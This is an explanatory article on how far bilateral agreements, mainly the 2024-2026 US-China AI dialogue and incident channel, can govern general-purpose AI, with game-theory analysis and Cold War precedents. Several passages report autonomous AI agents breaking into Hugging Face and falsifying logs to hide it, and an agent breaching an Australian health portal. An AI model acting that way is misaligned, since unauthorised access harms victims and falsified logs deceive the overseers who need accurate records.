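# How far bilateral agreements can govern general-purpose AI

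## What is a bilateral AI agreement, and which ones exist?

A bilateral AI agreement is an arrangement between two states about how they develop, test, use or respond to artificial intelligence. The best-known one is between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, whose governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Pairs of allies, such as the United Kingdom and Norway, have made their own arrangements, mostly about sharing methods for testing AI models. None of these is a treaty, and most commit the two sides to talk or to explore something rather than to do or give up anything specific.

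Companies sell access to AI models across borders, and some developers publish their models openly, so an agreement between two governments leaves out about 190 others and most of the people who will use the technology. How much two states can settle between themselves depends on the kind of promise they make and the kind of risk it is meant to address.

### Kinds of agreement and kinds of risk

A bilateral agreement has two parties. A plurilateral agreement joins a limited group of states, chosen by interest or capability, and is often open to later members. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls on nuclear technology. A multilateral agreement is open to all or nearly all states, like the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that destroy the ozone layer, which every member of the United Nations has joined. A third state is one outside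 the agreement, as India would be for any agreement between the United States and China.

A bilateral agreement can be a treaty, which is binding under international law, or a political commitment, which is not. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and admit each other's inspectors. A government that breaks a political commitment risks its reputation and retaliation by the other side, but not a legal claim. The statement on AI that British and Norwegian ministers signed in November 2026 explicitly creates no rights or obligations. Treaties can end too, as when the United States left the missile treaty in 2019, so the difference in legal force matters less than one might expect. But treaties usually include exact definitions and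 some means of checking compliance, while political commitments often have neither.

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of tasks and that people can adapt to uses the developer did not plan. A language model that drafts a company's letters may also be able to find flaws in the company's software. This range of uses makes it hard to write a rule about the model alone, as one can for a missile. A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest reached at the time.

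Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a criminal having a model write code for a cyberattack. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and power among many actors, without a single malicious user or faulty system. Military decision-making is one example. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Once one army does this, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and each may end up with less time to think than any of them wanted. Accidents fit neither category. In July 2026, for example, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face,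 a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and, according to an earlier VOA report, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Risks also differ in whose effort counts. In a mutual-restraint problem, such as an arms race, every capable party must hold back, so an agreement between two parties may be enough if no others are capable. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends largely on the least careful party. If one country lets anybody download a model that helps to design a pathogen, care taken elsewhere does little to protect anyone. A best-shot problem needs only one capable party, which might find a flaw in widely used software and publish the repair for all. An agreement between two leading states seems to suit mutual-restraint problems best and weakest-link problems worst. For best-shot problems it may be unnecessary, although it can speed up the sharing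 of solutions.

### The United States and China, 2024 to May 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. At their summit in Woodside, California, the previous November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had called for such a meeting of experts. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

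Each side then published its own account. Both described an exchange of views on the risks of AI and how to manage them, but the accounts shared little else. The Americans reported that they had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), omits those concerns. It reports that China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, neither of which appears in the American account. Neither side took on any obligations in Geneva. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

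Biden and Xi made a more substantive promise six months later, when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

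This sentence is the closest thing to a rule of conduct that the two governments have published on AI. But it covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves open how far AI may help to detect an attack, choose targets or advise the person who decides, and the two leaders attached no means of verification. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He would rather the two sides agree on red lines and more detailed controls, then bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. His proposal appears in a survey of Chinese opinion by the newsletter aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which also notes that the two governments had held no formal discussion of AI risks since 2024.

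President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended that gap, at least on paper. The official texts do not support later claims on some websites that the two presidents signed an "AI safety pact" there. The White House's fact sheet on the summit's outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Four days after the visit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

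Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they aimed to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Talks with that aim would address a weakest-link problem, whereas Lima had dealt with mutual restraint. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, aisafetychina reported, but they did not. In late July the two sides were still setting dates for a September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

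### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026 produced the current arrangement. There is no joint document, and each government issued its own list of outcomes. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

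The lists match closely on substance. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The text on the subject is only three sentences long in each language. The Americans call the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and set the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and set the exchange "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both sides counted an earlier exchange, presumably the meetings the weekend before the summit, where Bessent had focused on the channel.

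The name came from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. China's Foreign Ministry did not quite confirm this. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but it kept using "AI" itself. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system that outperforms people in nearly every field. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems, but a later document that imposed real duties would need a single definition that both sides accept.

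The two governments disagree about more than wording. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, while Xi, speaking at the White House, called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Three days after the visit, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for the global governance of AI and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Beijing therefore presents the bilateral talks as a step towards global governance, which Washington says it does not want.

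Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He did not describe this as a commitment, and neither official list from September mentions testing. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He said the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was not yet working seven weeks after the announcement.

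### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The main result in the Chinese government's readout, published the same day, was an agreement to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it records no joint decision on AI. The White House had not issued its own communiqué by that evening, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump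 odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

American officials described more than this once they were back in Washington. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no content, date or procedure. Even the phrase was a change, though, for a president who had long argued that regulation would give China the lead.

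The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He described at least two different rules, according to the Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that the two sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defensive gun that fires on an incoming missile faster than a sailor could react would break the first, broader rule but comply with the second. Even the narrower rule leaves "major" and "involved" undefined, and a person who approves a machine's plan in a few seconds is involved in some sense.

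Neither government has put this understanding in a written statement, as VOA confirmed in its report on Bessent's interview. The only source is one official's account of a conversation, though it is consistent with the Lima statement and Xi's repeated position on human control. Until Beijing publishes something similar, it is safer to treat the understanding as a report of shared intentions than as a commitment that either side could hold the other to.

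Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, told Reuters that the three summits had served Beijing's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there, which VOA covered, that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

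### What nobody has settled about the channel

The incident channel is the most practical item in the US-China arrangement and the least specified. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House set no date for opening it. The case for having one is still clear. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the scholars in aisafetychina's survey, warns that a government could mistake another country's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

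Much depends on which incidents trigger an alert, and the experts who spoke to VOA in the autumn of 2026 gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents during research, and would want both leaders told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems.

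Two incidents from 2026 show how the choice of threshold affects which incidents must be reported. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, since it shut down nothing comparable to a hospital. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. Read literally, Triolo's test would not require the United States to tell China about that breach, because the victim was in neither country. A bilateral channel gives Australia no right to a warning under any of these thresholds.

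Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. He argues that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot share incidents it does not know about. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Sharing incidents is awkward for rivals because a report that an agent escaped its test environment also reveals something about what the agent can do.

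Neither WGCU's report of Trump's briefing after Shenzhen nor Global Times' account of Xi's remarks on AI included an announcement that the channel had opened. A separate military arrangement is also pending. According to Xinhua's September list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but it is unclear from the list whether the memorandum will cover AI.

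The next occasion is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will attend. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, so AI could be discussed but is not certain to be.

### Agreements between partners

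Allies have less to hide from each other, and their agencies often already work together. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models. The institutes agreed to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. By the end of that year they had jointly evaluated one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The memorandum's current status is uncertain. Both institutes have since changed their emphasis and their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

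The British and Norwegian governments took a broader approach. Their ministers, Kanishka Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo on 12 November. It covers six areas: computing infrastructure, defence, AI security, international governance, research and innovation, and combining AI with other technologies such as biotechnology. On security, the British AI Security Institute and its counterpart AI Norway are to share best practices on testing and evaluation, working through the two countries' cybersecurity agencies for cybersecurity, and to exchange knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. Two ministries coordinate the work.

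Despite that detail, the ministers promised little that they could later be shown to have broken. They "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas", subject to each country's laws, policies and available resources. Their statement differs from the US-China arrangement mostly in how it is recorded and carried out. It is a single signed text in one language, and the officials who must act on it know who they are. It also requires much less trust, because neither country fears that the other will use AI against it. That limits what the statement can do about the most dangerous risks, because Britain and Norway can improve each other's testing but cannot restrain a race between two other states.

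| Parties and date | Form | Subject | What the parties promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, Geneva, May 2024 | Separate statements after a meeting | AI risk and safety | Nothing beyond the exchange of views itself |
| US and China, Lima, November 2024 | Political commitment in separate readouts | Nuclear weapons | To keep the decision to use them under human control |
| US and China, Beijing, May 2026 | Chinese announcement and Bessent's remarks; absent from the American fact sheet | AI in general | To hold a dialogue between governments |
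| US and China, Washington, September 2026 | Political commitment in two parallel texts | Risks and benefits of AI; incidents | To hold an exchange in or by November 2026 and to set up an incident channel |
| US and China, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's oral account only | Military AI | To keep humans involved in major military operations, by his account |
| UK and US, April 2024 | Memorandum of understanding; present standing uncertain | Testing of frontier models | To develop common methods, run a joint exercise and explore staff exchanges |
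| UK and Norway, November 2026 | Signed statement of intent, expressly non-binding | Six areas, including AI security and defence | To explore cooperation, including the sharing of testing practices |

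## What can two states achieve on their own?

Two governments can usually reach an agreement faster than twenty, because they have fewer interests to reconcile. The United States and China still disagree on a good deal, including the role of the United Nations and, as Camp and Bachman noted in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the values that rules for AI should reflect. Two governments can leave such questions aside, as these two did when they announced the incident channel, but a global agreement would have to settle at least some of them.

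Reciprocity is also more direct between two parties. If China broke a promise to hold back, the United States could stop holding back too, which would hurt China. In a group of twenty, the same response would also hurt the eighteen states that had kept their word, and each member might prefer to leave the punishment to others.

Two governments can also protect secrets more easily. A good test of whether a model helps to build a weapon shows which steps are difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the June 2026 executive order on AI provides for a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, because published thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. The same briefing suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest early subject for the two countries, since neither wants those capabilities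 to reach anyone else.

The last advantage, which is specific to AI, is that most developers of frontier models are in the United States or China, so the two governments have legal power over the companies that matter most. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one, according to Stanford University figures from the AI Index cited in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026). Brundage and Werner observed in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that Chinese systems tend to match the best American ones some months later. As long as developers elsewhere stay behind, the two governments could slow frontier development without a third state's agreement.

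### When mutual restraint holds

Even if both governments are able to hold back, either might break a promise to do so. A simple game-theory model shows what keeping the promise depends on. In each period, each government chooses whether to hold back on some dangerous line of AI development or to race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the American one first.

| | China holds back | China races |
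|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two states chose only once, both would race. A state that races earns 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races too. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the choice can change this, because a government that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later.

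How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a government gives to a payoff one period later. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. The factor also reflects the chance that the agreement will end for an unrelated reason, such as an election. Suppose each side holds back until it catches the other racing, then races permanently.

A government that keeps the agreement earns 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One that cheats earns 5 in the first period. If the other side finds out after one period, the cheat earns 1 in every period after that, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

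3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

If detection takes three periods, a state that cheats earns 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, for a total of 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + δ³/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ as before gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ³, so δ³ must be at least 0.5 and δ at least 0.79. With these payoffs, however long detection takes, a payoff received at detection must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. If detection takes twelve periods, δ must be at least 0.94.

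Elected governments may not be patient enough to sustain mutual restraint. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that Trump had two years left in office when he met Xi in Shenzhen. The talks that began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the last change of president. Detecting violations quickly helps because restraint can then hold between governments that care less about the distant future.

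The result fails if one period of cheating wins a permanent lead. Suppose the cheating state earns 5 at first and 4 in every later period. Its total is 5 + 4δ/(1 − δ), and after the same multiplication the condition for restraint becomes 3 ≥ 5 − δ, which no δ below 1 satisfies. Patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government values the permanent lead more. The net gain from cheating is 3 if δ is 0.5 and 11 if δ is 0.9. The same failure occurs whenever the lead is worth 3 or more per period, because the cheating state then does at least as well afterwards as it would have done under the agreement. Retaliation therefore no longer deters cheating, and only detection before the cheating state secures the lead can help.

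A high δ does not guarantee restraint, because racing is still each government's best reply if it expects the other to race. Even a political commitment can help, by setting out what each side should expect and what counts as cheating. The model also leaves out false alarms. Under the rule above, one mistaken accusation would end cooperation permanently, so real governments need some way to ask questions before they retaliate.

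### The hotline and the rules at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow-Washington hotline, a teleprinter link, in 1963 because their leaders had waited hours for each other's messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before. The two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was intervening in the war.

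The arrangement also grew in 1987, when the two countries agreed to establish Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications around the clock, and in 2013, when they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the line to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) concluded that telling Russia to stop "did not work, or worked too late". A hotline can correct a misunderstanding, but the interference did not result from one.

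Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often cite the US-Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres, agreed in 1987, as a model for the AI channel, and she warns against copying their limitations. Their history shows that hostile governments will use a direct line once they have one, but not that a war would have broken out without it. The hotline did not prevent a worldwide alert of American forces in October 1973.

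The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and their aircraft had been flying low over each other's ships. The two governments agreed on rules for keeping clear, banned mock attacks on each other's ships and arranged for naval officers to review incidents every year. They did not limit the size of their fleets or where they could sail. Britain concluded a similar agreement with Moscow in 1986.

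It is hard to tell how much difference the agreement made. Relations were already improving, and the two countries signed their first strategic arms agreements a day later, so confrontations might have become rarer anyway. The agreement also did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

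Neither arrangement had to overcome the temptation in the model. Neither navy wanted an accidental collision, and neither government wanted to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each gained by complying even if it cared little about the future. War on the Rocks calls such arrangements confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They are easy to abandon, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. An AI incident channel is a measure of this kind, but a promise to slow down AI development is not, because each side could gain by breaking it.

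### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi on cyber theft is the best precedent for a promise that a government might want to break. On 25 September, they said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. War on the Rocks judged at the time that even "agreement" was too formal a word for it. But both governments published identical wording, which The Diplomat's *Has U.S. Cyber Pressure Worked on China?* (2015) considered a breakthrough despite its loopholes. The United States maintained that it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so nearly all the new restraint had to come from China.

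The most detailed figures come from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

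But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye found a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The company gave more weight to other causes. Xi was centralising military hacking and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese operations. In May 2014, about when the decline began, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Shortly before the summit, the Obama administration also signalled that it was preparing sanctions. Kevin Mandia of FireEye thought that "they all contributed", according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

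Some of the decline in Chinese cyberattacks may have had causes other than restraint. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that many observers thought the hackers had become quieter and more selective. They may also have turned to other countries. Segal (2016), in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, cites figures from the Russian company Kaspersky showing that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye could see only what its clients and products detected, and The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* considered it virtually impossible to know the true level of intrusion.

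Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise. One gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. Even this did not clearly break the promise, because navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye could not see what happened to stolen data. A promise about AI that depended on a developer's purpose would have the same weakness.

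The promise spread quickly. China made a similar one to Britain a month later, and the G20, which includes Russia and Brazil, accepted the same rule in November 2015. The G20 might well have taken longer if its members had needed to draft the rule from scratch. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told The Hill that China would not have agreed at the G20 unless it was serious (*China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test*). But the spread of the wording is weak evidence of how governments behaved. In December 2018 the American and British governments accused hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security of stealing commercial secrets on a large scale, and Britain said this broke the promises China had made to it and to the G20.

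The promise probably recorded a change that American pressure and Xi's reforms had already begun, but it gave both governments a standard for judging later behaviour. It also led to two rounds of talks, guidelines for requesting help with cybercrime and a hotline between the US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security. Segal reports that the hotline was running by August 2016, eleven months after the summit, so it is too early to call the AI channel a failure just because it did not open within two months.

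### Talk or a signed limit?

The writers who disagree most about the current US-China talks all want them to continue, but they differ over what the talks should produce. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making concessions. The topics would include cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, China's access to American models, and any attempt to make China restrict its open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

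MacCarthy and Schonander take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as an example of what might follow. In their view, each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, so the two negotiated only when and where to say so. This makes the statement robust, since neither side wants to break it. But because it commits each side only to what it already wanted, it does little about a race in which each would rather go faster. Their earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), cites Soviet-American work on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques as a precedent for purely technical cooperation. But that work helped the two countries verify arms control agreements, the kind of deal MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

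R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further and advises Washington not to sign any agreement. The institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms. It fears that talks will drift into binding limits that the United States would observe and China would not. Cheating would be easy, it argues, because an inspector could not tell a compliant AI research programme from a non-compliant one. This corresponds to late detection in the model. If the secret work also gave the cheating state a lasting lead, the agreement would fail however patient the two states were.

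Others think the two governments should aim for more than talk. MacCarthy and Schonander report that former National Security Council official Chris McGuire wants agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Security experts from both countries have proposed red lines around nuclear systems and human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Brundage and Werner argue for commitments that each side can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites before their governments agreed on how to verify limits on such tests.

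These positions rest partly on different guesses about how soon a state would notice cheating and how long the resulting lead would last. Brundage and Werner give some reason to hope that the lead would be temporary. If Chinese developers can match American models within months, and extra computing power brings diminishing returns, a few months of cheating may not win a permanent advantage. That would change if AI systems sped up their own development enough for a small lead to grow. Nobody knows which case will apply, which is a good reason to try limits that a state could abandon without disaster before attempting larger ones.

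A comprehensive deal is unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A modest exchange may be easier to protect from disputes elsewhere in the relationship. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, Global Times reported. China objected, but three days later Xi Jinping called for coordination on AI risks.

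### The Washington Naval Treaty as a warning

R Street's main historical example of an agreed limit that failed is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. In R Street's account, the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction while the others were left with navies designed around the limits. R Street concludes that the treaty favoured the party willing to leave it.

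The Washington Naval Treaty had five parties, so it is an awkward guide to what two states can do. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese officers resented this ratio, all the more because Japan might have had to fight both larger navies at once. In a two-party treaty, the United States and China would also have to agree on a ratio, and China might well object to one that fixed an American lead. But neither would have to worry about other members combining against it.

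The dates do not support R Street's lesson very well either. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the treaty required two years' warning, so the other parties knew well in advance that its limits would end in December 1936. The United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, and Congress authorised a programme to reach the limits only in 1934. Low naval spending had restricted the US fleet as much as any commitment to Japan. After the treaty expired, the United States had far more industrial capacity than Japan, and it built far more ships during the war.

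In the model, a party that leaves openly after two years' notice gains little, because the others can start racing at the same time. Secret cheating is more dangerous, and R Street gives a better example of it. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had many parties and no inspections. R Street's point that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage is therefore stronger than its account of the naval treaty, but it is an argument against signing limits that nobody can check. The 1987 missile treaty shows that two rivals can sign limits they can check. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, long before the United States accused Russia of cheating and left.

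### What an incident channel needs at home

Even the incident channel, which requires no restraint, depends on institutions that neither country has fully built. If an autonomous agent from an American company broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid, Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether Washington had ordered an attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes this danger for military cyber operations. Before Washington could reassure Beijing, the company would have to notice what its agent had done and tell the US government. An official would then have to judge the report and have the authority to pass it on. Somebody in Beijing would need enough technical knowledge to assess the message and enough rank to act on it.

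In the United States, the first difficulty is getting the company to report. Delo notes that no federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. Some states have passed reporting laws. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing reporting procedures but is not a regulator.

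The next difficulty is that different American agencies hold the expertise and the authority. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models, according to Asia Society, but developers give it access voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Its annual budget is $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, by Delo's figures. The security agencies have more power but less experience with such tests. Under the June executive order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, but this too is voluntary and mainly concerns cyber capabilities. The Treasury Department, which leads the talks with China, has only a small staff working on AI. R Street would prefer that the Treasury have no part in setting technical norms.

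China's government has more power over its companies, but it has divided that power among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and the security services. None of them specialises in evaluating frontier models. Many of the best technical experts work in research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. The body that most resembles the American centre, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions and does not itself test models. Asia Society expects this mismatch to make it harder to decide who should talk to whom.

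MacCarthy and Schonander blame the problems at the 2024 Geneva meeting on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Asia Society instead thinks both delegations came from general diplomatic and security offices, and that this is the main reason the talks did not outlast the Biden administration. Either account supports Paul Triolo's view that the US-China channel needs dedicated technical staff.

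Those staff would also need practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs. American and Chinese officials began to form that habit after the 2015 promise by rehearsing their response to cyber incidents in tabletop exercises. They could hold a similar exercise on an escaped AI agent without either side revealing a real incident, and both governments would learn where a warning is likely to get stuck.

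## How fast do AI capabilities spread to other states?

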